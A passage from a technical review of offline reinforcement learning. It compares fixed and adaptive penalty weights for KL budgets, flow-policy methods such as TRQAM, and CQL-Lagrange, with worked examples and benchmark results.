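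They report that comparison as a chart, but their final results give exact returns for BEAR and for a simplified version with a fixed weight. Averaged over each robot's five datasets, the returns are:

| Robot | BEAR (adaptive α) | Simplified version (fixed α) |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,015 | 2,412 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,326 | 6,168 |
| Hopper | 1,476 | 1,902 |
| Walker2d | 2,536 | 2,857 |

These gaps overstate the benefit of a fixed weight, because the simplified version also calculates the critic's targets differently. On Hopper, the whole gap comes from the dataset without noise, where BEAR scored 0. On the other four Hopper datasets, BEAR averaged 1,845 and the simplified version 1,794.

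The experiment shows that adaptation is unnecessary if a user can find a good α by testing policies in a simulator. The rising α cannot explain the whole result, since the search also included thresholds up to 30 times the recommended one. But each robot got its own α, so the experiment did not test the main reason for using a target divergence, which is that one setting should work across different reward scales. Testing that advantage would require choosing one α and one threshold ε on some tasks and applying them unchanged to others. The experiment also used MMD estimated from samples, so the result may not carry over to a KL budget with a more accurate estimate.

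Changing α during training can help even without feedback from the divergence. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, cite the BRAC result and set α with a hand-written schedule. α starts high, to protect the policy while the critic is still poor, and falls in steps as the policy begins to converge. The schedule did better than a constant α on most of the simulated walking and running tasks. BEAR's multiplier, by contrast, tightened the constraint as training went on. A drawback of a falling schedule is that someone has to decide when to lower α and by how much.

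### Errors in the behaviour model

Tuning α can only control how far the policy diverges from a model of the behaviour policy. If that model is wrong, α can settle while the policy's divergence from the actual behaviour policy misses the target.

Suppose the program fits one Gaussian to the two physicians' doses. The fitted mean is 3.8 mg and the standard deviation about 2.8 mg. A policy that gives about 4 mg, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mg, has a measured KL divergence of 1.24. A policy with the same spread around 2 mg has a measured divergence of 1.44. The program would therefore treat 4 mg, which neither physician gave, as closer to the data than 2 mg, which makes up 70% of the doses.

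More flexible models reduce this error. Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that variational autoencoders, which are often used to model behaviour, often fit data badly when it has several separate clusters. They instead use a flow-based model, which gives an explicit probability density for each action. Wu and colleagues also tried estimating KL without a behaviour model, by training a second network to distinguish the policy's actions from the recorded ones. This performed about as well after tuning but was more sensitive to its settings, possibly because the two networks train against each other.

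Even an accurate model may describe behaviour that isn't worth staying close to. *Keep Doing What Worked* (2020) keeps the KL constraint but changes the reference. Its simpler version models all the recorded actions, while the other imitates only the parts of the data that did at least as well as the current policy would. This filtered reference covers all the data at first and narrows towards the best recorded behaviour as the policy improves. A small budget around a good reference can allow more improvement than a large budget around a poor one. If the budget is zero, the method reduces to learning the filtered reference. However, filtering depends on value estimates, so errors in those estimates can affect the reference as well as the policy.

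### Noise and delay

The divergence estimate in step 4 is noisy. In the three-action example with α = 1.5, the log-ratio for a single action has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.50. Averaging over 256 states reduces the standard deviation to 0.03, still about a third of the budget. A small step size makes α respond to the average over many batches, so most of this noise cancels. Dong and colleagues also smooth the estimate with a moving average, which slows the response.

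The resulting delay depends on the direction of the change. In the example with rewards ten times larger, raising α from 1.5 to 10 with a step size of 0.001 takes roughly 1,600 logarithmic updates, even if the policy adapts instantly. That is a small part of a 500,000-step run, but the critic's targets contain the inflated value of C throughout those updates.

α can take much longer to fall than to rise. Since KL is never negative, the measured gap D̂ − ε can be large and positive but can't go below −ε, apart from noise. With ε = 0.10 and a step size of 0.001, α can shrink by at most 0.01% per update, so halving it takes at least 6,900 updates. If α starts at 150 and the right value is 15, getting there would take more than 23,000 updates, during which the policy does little but copy the data. A larger step size speeds this up but risks overshooting. In the same example, a single logarithmic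 update with a step size of 1 would take α from 1.5 to about 135.

### One average for many states

The budget usually applies to the average divergence over states, and a low average can hide a large divergence in a few of them. Suppose the three-action state makes up a tenth of the data, and in all other states the critic assigns every action the same value. The policy then copies the data in those other states at any α above zero, so an average budget of 0.10 allows a divergence of 1.0 in the three-action state. This lowers α to 0.67. The policy chooses C there 31% of the time and earns 1.14, less than the 1.28 it would earn by copying the data, even though the average divergence meets the target exactly.

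This uneven use of the budget would make sense if the critic were accurate, because it puts the divergence where it brings the most reward. But a large difference between the critic's estimates may also come from a large error.

A separate coefficient for each state is one remedy. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, give a formula for it in an appendix. Their method trains the policy partly in simulations from learned models of the environment, and tilts a reference policy μ with the critic. The formula needs a limit d on the divergence in each state and a lowest permitted coefficient α₀. It rests on two inequalities. Since log Z is at least the average of Q/α under μ,

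$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\alpha\,\|\,\mu) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[Q]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[Q]\Big)$$

And since a smaller coefficient raises the critic's average, the first expectation is never higher than it would be at α₀. The divergence therefore stays below d if

$$\alpha(s) = \max\left(\alpha_0,\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\alpha_0}}[Q]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[Q]}{d}\right)$$

The program can calculate the coefficient α directly from sampled actions instead of adjusting it step by step, so α doesn't lag behind changes in the critic. States where the critic's value estimates differ widely between actions automatically get a heavier penalty.

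Because of the inequalities, the actual divergence can be far below the target d. In the three-action example, with the behaviour policy as the reference, d = 0.10 and α₀ = 1, the formula gives α = 5.0 and an actual divergence of 0.006. With α₀ = 0.1, it gives α = 26.8 and a divergence of 0.0002. Lowering the floor α₀ to give the policy more freedom can therefore restrict it further.

In Guo and colleagues' method, μ is a slowly updated copy of the learned policy, so the formula limits how far the policy moves from its recent versions. If μ were a model of π_b instead, the formula would limit how far the policy moves from the data in each state. Their benchmark results are weak evidence for either version, because the settings they list include a fixed α of 0.1.

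## Holding a KL budget with flow policies

Dual descent requires measuring the divergence at every training step. This is easy with a Gaussian policy, because a short formula gives the probability density of any action. Flow policies can represent several distinct behaviors in the data, such as the two physicians' doses, but they generate each action in many steps without computing its probability density.

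### Why the divergence between actions is hard to compute

A flow policy starts from random noise X₀ and moves it to an action X₁ along a learned velocity v:

$$\frac{dX_\tau}{d\tau} = v(X_\tau,\tau;s), \qquad 0\le\tau\le 1$$

Here τ measures progress in generating one action, not time in the environment. To train the network v by imitation, we mix a recorded action a with noise X₀ to get (1 − τ)X₀ + τa, and v learns to predict a − X₀ from this mixture. To act, the policy follows v in small steps, typically ten.

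The density of the resulting action depends on how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around it:

$$\log\pi(a|s) = \log p_0(X_0) - \int_0^1 \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\right)d\tau$$

Computing the trace exactly takes one derivative pass per action dimension at every step. With 25 action dimensions and ten flow steps, that is 250 passes. Computing the KL divergence also requires the density of the same action under π_b, so the program must run the behaviour flow backwards from the action to its noise, with another 250 derivative passes.

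Diffusion policies, which also generate actions in many steps, have the same problem. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids it by penalising the divergence between whole generation paths. Dong and colleagues' TRQAM (Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching) uses a path divergence for flow policies and adds a budget.

### The divergence over whole paths

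The calculation needs a version of the flow that adds fresh noise at every step. With step size h and standard Gaussian noise ξ, the behaviour flow v_b becomes

$$X_{\tau+h} = X_\tau + h\Big(2v_b(X_\tau,\tau) - \frac{X_\tau}{\tau}\Big) + \sqrt{h}\,\nu(\tau)\,\xi, \qquad \nu(\tau)^2 = \frac{2(1-\tau)}{\tau}$$

In the limit of small steps, this process produces the same distribution of actions as the original flow. (The formula divides by zero at τ = 0, so a program needs a finite version of the first step.) The learned process uses v in place of v_b and is otherwise the same.

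From any given point, both processes take a Gaussian step with the same variance, and the means differ by 2h(v − v_b). The KL divergence for one step is therefore the squared difference in means divided by twice the variance. Adding up the steps gives the path divergence:

$$D_{\text{path}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau} \frac{h\,\tau}{1-\tau}\,\big\|v(X_\tau,\tau)-v_b(X_\tau,\tau)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The expectation is over paths from the learned process and contains no densities or traces. With ten steps, the weight on the squared difference rises from 0 at the first step to 0.9 at the last. If the velocities differed by the same amount everywhere, the last step would contribute 47% of the total, because little noise is left there to mask a difference.

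The path divergence is an upper limit on the divergence between actions. The chain rule for KL divergence splits it into two parts:

$$D_{\text{path}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{learned paths to } a\,\|\,\text{behaviour paths to } a\big)\Big]$$

The last term is never negative. It is zero when the learned process and the behaviour process have the same distribution over paths to each final action. A process that only reweights final actions therefore has a path-level KL equal to its action-level KL, and any other process that produces the same actions has a larger path-level KL. This is why Gao and colleagues can prove that penalising paths and penalising actions lead to the same optimal policy.

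For flow policies, the argument holds only if the action X₁ is independent of the starting noise X₀. Training can't change the distribution of X₀, so if X₀ partly determined the action, changing the later steps could not produce the tilted policy exactly. The noise schedule ν, which is called *memoryless* in the literature, removes this dependence by being very large near τ = 0.

### Carrying the critic's gradient back

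The critic rates only finished actions, but the velocity needs a correction at every step. Differentiating the critic's estimate through all the steps of the learned flow is the direct approach. Li and Levine (2026), in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, explain that this is unstable because any badly behaved derivative in the flow compounds from step to step. Their method, QAM, passes the critic's gradient back through the behaviour flow instead, which the policy update does not change:

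$$q_1 = \nabla_a Q(s,X_1), \qquad q_{\tau-h} = q_\tau + h\,\Big[\nabla_x\Big(2v_b-\frac{x}{\tau}\Big)\Big]^{\!\top} q_\tau$$

The vector q_τ, called the *lean adjoint* up to a sign, estimates how a change at time τ would affect the final value. It omits some terms of the full derivative, but those terms are zero at the optimum, so the optimum stays the same. The program then trains the velocity by regression towards the target

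$$v_b(X_\tau,\tau) + \frac{1-\tau}{\alpha\,\tau}\,q_\tau$$

With a perfect fit, this produces the tilted policy for the coefficient α. QAM keeps α fixed and TRQAM adjusts it. For given values of q, doubling α halves every velocity correction and divides the path divergence by four.

A one-dimensional case can be solved exactly. Let π_b be a standard Gaussian and let the critic's estimate rise at a constant slope g. Solving for q in the limit of small steps gives the correction

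$$v - v_b = \frac{g}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{1-\tau}{\tau^2+(1-\tau)^2}$$

Substituting this into the path divergence gives g²/(2α²). The KL divergence between π_b and the tilted policy, whose mean is shifted by g/α, has the same value, so the paths add no extra divergence.

In this example, a KL budget of 0.5 lets a Gaussian policy shift its mean by one standard deviation of the recorded actions, and a budget of 4 lets it shift by 2.8 standard deviations. If an action has 21 dimensions, as in OGBench's humanoid tasks, a budget of 0.5 spread evenly across them allows a shift of only 0.22 standard deviations in each.

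### The estimate and the update

Dong and colleagues first train the behaviour flow by imitation for 300,000 steps and start the learned flow as a copy, so the divergence begins at zero. Training then follows the usual loop of critic, policy and α updates, with ten critics and batches of 256 rows. For each state in a batch, the program generates a noisy path from the learned flow, carries the critic's gradient back along it, and moves the velocity towards its target at the current α. It then averages the path divergence over the batch, adds the result to a moving average with a weight of 10%, and applies the additive dual update with a step size of 0.01. α starts at 1 and stays between 0.01 and 100.

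The estimate takes almost no extra computation because the regression loss already contains the velocity differences. Backpropagating the gradient takes more. Its share of the training time grew from 9% for a policy network with 0.84 million parameters to 21% for one with 202 million.

Smoothing mattered little. On one task from each of ten domains, the average success rate was 73% with the default settings and 70% with either ten times heavier smoothing or none. The step size for α mattered more. Reducing it tenfold lowered the average to 70%, but raising it tenfold lowered the average to 62% and cut success on a giant maze from 48% to 4%.

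### Inside the sampling process, or an extra term in the loss

A simpler way to enforce a budget is to keep QAM's coefficient fixed and add the measured divergence to the loss, with an adjustable weight w. Dong and colleagues call this *external* regularisation. They call their own version *internal* because they derive it from a sampling process that contains α. They argue that the critic can outweigh an external penalty during training, whereas the internal coefficient controls the paths directly.

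Their formulas suggest that the two are closer than this. In the published algorithm, α cancels out of the rule that generates the paths. It affects only the regression target, so the internal version also works through the loss. Setting the derivative of the external loss to zero, with ten steps and a fixed coefficient α₀, gives the same target as the internal version with

$$\alpha = \alpha_0\Big(1+\frac{w}{20}\Big)$$

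The external weight therefore has the same effect as the internal coefficient but needs much larger values. Making the constraint ten times stronger takes a weight of 180. If the cap of 100 applied to both versions, the external one could make the constraint at most six times stronger. It also can't weaken the constraint below α₀, because w is never negative.

On the Robomimic robot-arm tasks, where QAM collapsed, the internal version kept the divergence close to the budget at all six settings from 0.01 to 1.5. With the external version, the divergence drifted well above the budget and success rates fell. A run with a larger step size for w would show whether this difference comes from the form of the penalty or just its scale.

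### Results on 50 tasks

The main comparison covers 50 OGBench tasks, five in each of ten domains, with eight training runs per task. The domains include mazes for a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid, and puzzles and cube-moving tasks for a robot arm. After a million offline training steps, TRQAM had an overall success rate of 68%, compared with 35% for QAM. The strongest competitor, DSRL, reached 46%. It leaves the flow unchanged offline and learns which noise to feed into it.

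| Domain | Tuned budget ε | QAM | Best of six competitors | TRQAM, tuned ε | TRQAM, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, large | 1.0 | 62 | 86 | 89 | 89 |
| Ant maze, giant | 0.5 | 29 | 29 | 41 | 41 |
| Humanoid maze, medium | 0.5 | 64 | 93 | 84 | 84 |
| Humanoid maze, large | 0.5 | 4 | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| Scene | 0.5 | 64 | 80 | 79 | 79 |
| Puzzle 3×3 | 2.0 | 15 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Puzzle 4×4 | 4.0 | 1 | 61 | 99 | 62 |
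| Two cubes | 0.5 | 71 | 72 | 81 | 81 |
| Three cubes | 0.5 | 19 | 34 | 50 | 50 |
| Four cubes | 1.0 | 18 | 18 | 19 | 14 |
| All 50 tasks | | 35 | 46 | 68 | 63 |

The two puzzle domains account for more than half of TRQAM's lead over QAM. Its lead over DSRL is spread more widely.

Dong and colleagues tuned TRQAM and its competitors differently. For the competitors, they reused the settings that Li and Levine had found best in each domain after trying 6 to 20 per method. For TRQAM, they chose among eight budgets, using two tasks per domain and separate training runs. The difference in tuning can't explain much of the result, because TRQAM still reaches 63% with a single budget of 0.5 for every task.

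To isolate the effect of adaptation, the researchers compared a constant coefficient with the external and internal adaptive penalties on two tasks, one involving three cubes and the other a medium humanoid maze. Both adaptive versions did much better than the constant. In the main results, QAM scored 56% on the cube task and 33% on the maze, while TRQAM scored 87% on both.

The choice of maze task favours adaptation, though. QAM matched or beat TRQAM on three of the other four tasks in that domain, and on two of them QAM succeeded every time. The fixed coefficient fails badly on some tasks in the domain and works on others, even though the robot and the recorded data are the same.

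On the same maze task, Dong and colleagues trained each method with and without the initial imitation stage. TRQAM learned much faster with it, but QAM's learning curves were nearly the same either way, probably because QAM moved away from the imitated behaviour too quickly to benefit.

### How well the budget held

With a budget of 0.5, the average path divergence was between 0.498 and 0.501 on one task from each OGBench domain, with two runs per task. During training, the typical deviation from the budget was 5%, and it stayed below 13% 95% of the time. These figures describe the smoothed estimate that the controller adjusts, so the divergence in single batches varies more.

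Control was less accurate on small artificial problems. For a mixture of Gaussians in 16 dimensions, a budget of 0.5 led to a path divergence of 1.45. In two dimensions, a budget of 3.5 led to a divergence of 2.41.

The divergence between actions is even harder to predict, because the budget only limits it from above. Dong and colleagues computed it with the exact density formula on these small problems. On the Gaussian mixtures, it was always at least about 40% of the path divergence. But on the "swiss roll", a two-dimensional spiral-shaped dataset, the action divergence was only 0.63, or 23% of the path divergence of 2.72. On another dataset, with eight clusters, raising the budget from 2.5 to 3.0 raised the path divergence from 2.38 to 2.89 but lowered the action divergence from 2.25 to 0.87. In these cases, the learned paths are far from the ideal ones, for which the two divergences would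 be equal.

### Choosing the budget

Dong and colleagues tested KL budgets from 0.5 to 4 in steps of 0.5, on one task per domain with eight runs each. Success changed smoothly with the budget. The lowest budgets did best on both humanoid mazes and all three cube domains. The exception was puzzle 4×4, where every increase in the budget helped.

The size of the state space doesn't determine which budget a user should choose. The paper attributes the exception to the puzzle's large state space, but it also says the giant ant maze has the largest state space in the benchmark. For offline training in that maze, the researchers chose a budget of 0.5 because it was the most stable. They raised it to 3.0 only when the policy began to practise in the simulator, where a tight limit slowed learning.

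Where 0.5, the smallest budget in the sweep, performed best, an even smaller budget might do better. The researchers chose 0.1 for two of the three Robomimic tasks, whose data come from people operating the robot.

### A budget on the size of a correction

Mu and Zhang (2026), in *DeFlow*, avoid the density problem by never training the flow on the critic. The flow imitates the data and proposes an action, and a small second network adds a correction Δ. The budget δ limits the average squared correction per action dimension:

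$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\Delta\|^2/d\big] \le \delta$$

Here d is the number of action dimensions. A multiplier α enforces the limit through the logarithmic update. The program normalises the critic's estimates as TD3+BC does. If actions range from −1 to 1, a budget of 0.01 allows a typical correction of 0.1 in each dimension.

This budget has a more direct meaning than a KL divergence, but it ignores how the recorded actions are distributed. A correction from 2 mg to 4 mg counts the same whether the data contain many doses near 4 mg or none. KL divergence ignores the distance between actions, so it heavily penalises a rare action even if common ones lie right beside it. Ha, Lee and Park (2026) object to KL penalties for this reason in *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows*. Their method measures each correction against a Gaussian centred on the proposed action.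 Its ideal policy tilts a blurred version of π_b, so an unrecorded action close to recorded ones can still have a reasonable probability.

Mu and Zhang describe their limit as a stand-in for a trust region. It applies on average, does not guarantee that an action is near the data, and still requires the user to choose δ. They compared DeFlow with FQL, which trains a one-step policy to imitate a flow with a fixed penalty. DeFlow scored higher on OGBench tasks with two cubes (40% against 29%) and on the 3×3 puzzle (43% against 30%), but lower on medium humanoid mazes (48% against 58%). The two methods also use different policies, so the gaps do not measure the value of an adaptive weight. FQL scored 44% on two cubes in TRQAM's experiments, compared with 29% here, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table above.

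### Reusing the controller with other flow policies

*QAMM* (Gong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses TRQAM's controller to train a policy that needs only two network calls per action. Its network predicts the average velocity over a long interval, so one call can replace several steps of an ordinary flow. Training still requires paths with many steps. QAMM builds them by generating an action and then working backwards from it, adding noise, so they may differ from the paths the learned process would follow.

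The sum of velocity differences is then no longer a true KL divergence for the learned process. Gong and colleagues call it a "path-KL surrogate" and say that it does not certify a limit on the two-call policy's divergence. The controller can keep the surrogate at the target while the actual divergence of the policy in use is higher or lower.

The researchers tested the method on ten humanoid maze tasks, with two training runs against eight for the competing methods. On the large mazes it averaged 40% with the standard settings and 48% with tuned ones, above TRQAM's average. The tuned version raised the budget from 0.5 to 0.75 but also changed how the critic computed its targets, so the improvement can't be definitely attributed to the larger budget. The researchers also used one of the two reported runs to choose the settings. They call the comparison descriptive and claim no statistical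 significance.

*Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* keeps the dual update but removes the compute-heavy backward pass. It replaces q_τ with τ times the critic's gradient at the final action. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, the exact value is τg/(τ² + (1 − τ)²), so the approximation has the right sign and is too small by at most a factor of two. The method, SQAM, builds its training paths by adding noise to finished actions, so its divergence estimate is approximate too.

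SQAM averaged 75% on the same 50 tasks, against 68% for TRQAM. The comparison reuses TRQAM's original runs, so it doesn't independently confirm the 68%. SQAM's largest gain was on four cubes (54% against 19%). It did worse on the 4×4 puzzle (85% against 99%) and on two cubes (58% against 81%).

Much of the improvement comes from a change to the critic. SQAM adds this term to the critic's loss, usually with c = 0.3:

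$$c\,\big(Q(s,a_\pi)-Q(s,a_{\text{data}})\big)$$

The term lowers the critic's estimate for the policy's own action relative to the recorded one. On one three-cube task and one four-cube task, with four runs each, it raised SQAM's success by 49 and 78 points, respectively. It raised TRQAM's success by 18 and 23 points even though the KL budget was active throughout, so limiting the divergence had not removed the harm from critic errors.

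### Why adaptation helped here but not in the earlier test

Wu and colleagues found that a fixed weight did slightly better than BEAR's adaptive one. With flow policies, adaptive weights did better than fixed ones. Both comparisons used fixed weights that researchers had selected by running policies in a simulator, so tuning doesn't obviously explain why the results differ.

A more likely explanation is how each method measures distance from the behaviour policy. BEAR's threshold could be out of reach even for a perfect copy of that policy. TRQAM's estimate is exactly zero for a perfect copy, and training starts from such a copy, so the controller can reach its target.

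Wu and colleagues' simpler policies usually did well with a well-chosen fixed weight, whereas QAM's training could break down completely under a fixed weight. A controller that raises α when the policy moves too far can interrupt such a breakdown.

The tasks may also matter. The walking and running robots in the earlier test receive rewards continuously, whereas many OGBench tasks give a reward only for success. On those tasks, the critic's estimates can stay nearly flat until the value of success has spread back to earlier states, so a constant that suits one stage of training may be wrong for another.

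No experiment changes these factors one at a time, but *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* tests constant values of α by switching off the dual update and trying 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 on one task from each domain. The best value was 0.1 on the giant ant maze and 10 on the 3×3 puzzle, but 0.1 failed on the puzzle and 10 failed on the large ant maze. A single KL budget transferred much better in TRQAM's experiments, where using 0.5 on every task lowered the average score by five points, almost entirely because of the 4×4 puzzle.

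## Budgets on value gaps and on data likelihood

Dual descent can also constrain quantities other than the divergence between two policies. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) can adjust its penalty to limit how far the critic rates other actions above the recorded ones. ACPO, a method from 2026, adjusts its penalty to keep the policy's actions probable enough under a model of the data.

### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions

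CQL leaves the policy update alone and changes what the critic learns. Kumar and colleagues add a term to the critic's loss that lowers high estimates and raises the estimates for recorded actions:

$$\min_Q\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}[Q(s,a)]\Big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

Here y is the usual training target. The logarithm of summed exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum, so the first bracket, the *value gap*, measures how much higher the best-rated actions score than the recorded ones. CQL takes the recorded actions directly from the data, so it needs no model of π_b.

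Suppose the critic can assign any value to each action. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(s,a) to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a)-\alpha\Big(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}-1\Big)$$

where μ is the policy that chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q). An action that μ favours more than the data do loses value, and an action that μ neglects gains some. Averaged over the recorded actions, the changes cancel. If an action never occurs in the data, no squared error holds its estimate up, and only the way the network generalises stops it from falling forever.

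In the three-action example, where C is rare and overrated, the targets are 1, 2 and 4 and the true values are 1, 2 and 0. Solving the equation for several coefficients gives:

| α | Estimates for A, B, C | Value gap | Highest-rated action | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 2.00, 4.00 | 2.85 | C | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1.01, 2.00, 3.29 | 2.29 | C | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.07, 1.93, 1.32 | 1.28 | B | 2 |
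| 1 | 1.33, 1.36, −0.76 | 0.78 | B | 2 |
| 2 | 1.43, 1.15, −1.28 | 0.71 | A | 1 |

Even a small penalty ranks C below B, because C makes up only 1% of the data and the deduction is divided by that share. A large penalty ranks the most common action first, whatever its value. The coefficients in this table apply to the critic's loss, so they are not comparable with KL penalty coefficients.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *ACL-QL*, show the same trade-off in training. They ran CQL on HalfCheetah with α at 1, 10 and 20, and α = 20 did better on expert data and worse on random data. Their method learns a separate weight for each state-action pair.

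### How large α must be

Kumar and colleagues wanted a critic that does not overestimate the policy it trains. They prove that, with high probability, the critic's average estimate for the policy's actions is no higher than the policy's true value in any recorded state if

$$\alpha\,\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_b(a|s)}-1\Big)\;\ge\;\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{N(s)}}\quad\text{for every recorded } s$$

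N(s) is the number of rows for state s, R_max is the largest possible reward, and C depends on the noise in the rewards and transitions and on the confidence required. The theorem sets μ equal to the policy π. The left side is the amount CQL deducts from the policy's value in one backup, and the right side is the most sampling error can add.

The α that the theorem requires falls as 1/√N, so four times as much data halves it. With unlimited data, any positive α is enough. This is also the rate at which α has to shrink for a penalty's bias to fall as fast as the critic's error.

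The sum on the left equals Σ(π − π_b)²/π_b, the chi-squared divergence. In the three-action state, it is 0.43 for a policy that always picks A, 2.4 for one that always picks B and 99 for one that always picks C. The corresponding KL divergences are 0.36, 1.24 and 4.61. Relative to common actions, CQL therefore penalises rare actions much more heavily than a KL penalty does. The sum is zero for a policy that copies the data, so no α meets the condition. The guarantee is strongest where the policy departs furthest from the data, and a critic is also most likely to be wrong there.

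The basic proof assumes a separate value for every state and action. Kumar and colleagues extend it to linear critics and, under further assumptions, to some neural networks. They also checked the bound directly, by subtracting the policy's actual return from the critic's prediction on three Hopper datasets:

| Hopper data | CQL | CQL without raising recorded actions | BEAR | Lowest of 20 critics |
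|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained controller | −7 | −157 | 4 | 885,000 |
| Recorded while a controller was learning | −11 | −23 | 1,399 | 2,470 |
| Half-trained controller and expert | −43 | −151 | 66 | 24,050 |

Only the two CQL versions underestimated on all three datasets. Raising the estimated values of the recorded actions made the underestimates much smaller, and on the first dataset it increased the return from 1,028 to 1,866.

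### A penalty on Q is a penalty on the policy

CQL has no explicit policy constraint, but lowering an action's estimated value discourages the policy from choosing it. Goo and Niekum (2022), in *Know Your Boundaries*, make the connection exact for policies trained with an entropy bonus. Suppose a method subtracts a penalty p(s,a) from the critic's estimate. Define a reference policy that favours actions with low penalties:

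$$\pi_p(a|s)=\frac{e^{-p(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{-p(s,a')}}$$

Let H(π) be the policy's entropy and Z_p(s) the logarithm of the denominator. Writing out the KL divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)-p(s,a)]+H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_p)+Z_p(s)$$

Z_p does not depend on the policy, so both sides have the same maximiser. A penalty on Q is therefore equivalent to a KL penalty towards π_p. The critic's targets need a correction for Z_p in the next state. An implementation can skip this correction only if Z_p is nearly the same in every state.

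If p = −log π_b, the reference is the behaviour policy and the result is an ordinary KL penalty. CQL's penalty gives a different reference, which changes with α. In the three-action example at α = 0.1, its probabilities are 0.52, 0.45 and 0.03 for A, B and C, which is close to a support constraint that excludes C and treats A and B alike. At α = 2, the probabilities are 0.78, 0.22 and 0.003, so A is even more probable under the reference than in the data. This is consistent with Goo and Niekum's warning that a CQL penalty strong enough to exclude unrecorded actions may reduce the policy to mimicking the dataset.

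### CQL-Lagrange

To avoid choosing α directly, Kumar and colleagues set a threshold τ on the value gap and let the program adjust α:

$$\min_Q\max_{\alpha\ge0}\;\alpha\,\big(\text{value gap}-\tau\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

If the gap exceeds τ, α rises, which lowers the critic's estimates for overvalued actions. If the gap is below τ, α falls towards zero. In the three-action example, a threshold of 1.28 gives α = 0.1.

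The value gap is closer to a divergence than it looks. Since log μ is Q minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials,

$$\text{value gap}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_b\,\|\,\mu)+H(\pi_b)$$

For a given dataset, a limit on the gap is therefore a limit on the KL divergence from the data to μ, shifted by the entropy of the data. The gap can't fall below that entropy, which is 0.65 in the example, so with τ = 0.5, α would rise forever. The same τ also allows less divergence when the recorded behaviour is more random.

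Unlike a KL budget on a tilted policy, τ depends on the reward scale, because μ uses exp(Q) with no adjustable temperature. Suppose all rewards in the example are ten times smaller. Without any penalty, μ is then nearly uniform and the gap is 1.21, below the threshold of 1.28, so α falls to zero and the critic still assigns C the highest value. A KL budget would have kept the policy unchanged.

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum, so the gap also depends on the number of action dimensions. If each dimension runs from −1 to 1, a critic that rates every action equally has a gap of 0.69 per dimension, or 4.2 for HalfCheetah's six dimensions and 16.6 for a robot hand with 24. A threshold below this gap forces the critic to form peaks around the recorded actions even if it overrates nothing.

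This may help explain what happened when Kumar and colleagues tried thresholds of 2, 5 and 10. At 2, α sometimes reached the millions and some estimates fell to about −1,000,000. They settled on two values:

| Tasks | Threshold τ | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking and running robots (the MuJoCo tasks) | 10 | Estimates stayed stable at both 5 and 10 |
| Kitchen (a robot arm) and Adroit (a robot hand), with human demonstrations | 5 | At 10, estimates sometimes grew beyond 1,000,000 |

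They made these choices by looking at the critic's estimates on the dataset, without running the policies.

They then compared the adaptive version, with τ = 10, against a constant α of 5. The first four rows are total returns, and the AntMaze rows are success rates.

| Task and data | Adaptive α | Fixed α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained controller | 1,866 | 1,583 |
| Hopper, half-trained controller and expert | 3,628 | 3,589 |
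| Walker2d, recorded while a controller was learning | 1,227 | 1,056 |
| Walker2d, random actions and expert | 4,183 | 3,935 |
| AntMaze medium, diverse | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| AntMaze large, play | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| AntMaze large, diverse | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The table omits one result, for Hopper data recorded while a controller was learning. Kumar and colleagues report a return of 1,866.1 for the adaptive version and 1,002.8 for the fixed one, and call this a clear benefit. The 1,866.1 looks like a copying error, because they report the same figure for the half-trained controller and give the return on this dataset as 1,563.2 elsewhere in the paper. The adaptive version would still be well ahead with the lower figure.

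The gains are mostly modest on the walking robots but large on the mazes. The BRAC experiment tuned the fixed weight separately for each robot, so it could not show whether a threshold transfers across tasks better than a fixed weight. On the mazes, one threshold and one fixed weight were each used for several tasks, and the threshold transferred better. However, only one fixed weight was tested, so a different one might have narrowed the gap.

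*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2023) applies CQL-Lagrange to zero-shot reinforcement learning, which trains one model on data without rewards and later derives a policy for whatever reward function a user supplies. This problem is harder because the penalty has to lower the estimates for unrecorded actions across a range of tasks. Jeen and colleagues first tried constant values of α, but performance was fragile and no constant worked reliably across environments. They switched to a threshold of 50, or 45 on D4RL, so the thresholds from the original CQL experiments did not transfer.

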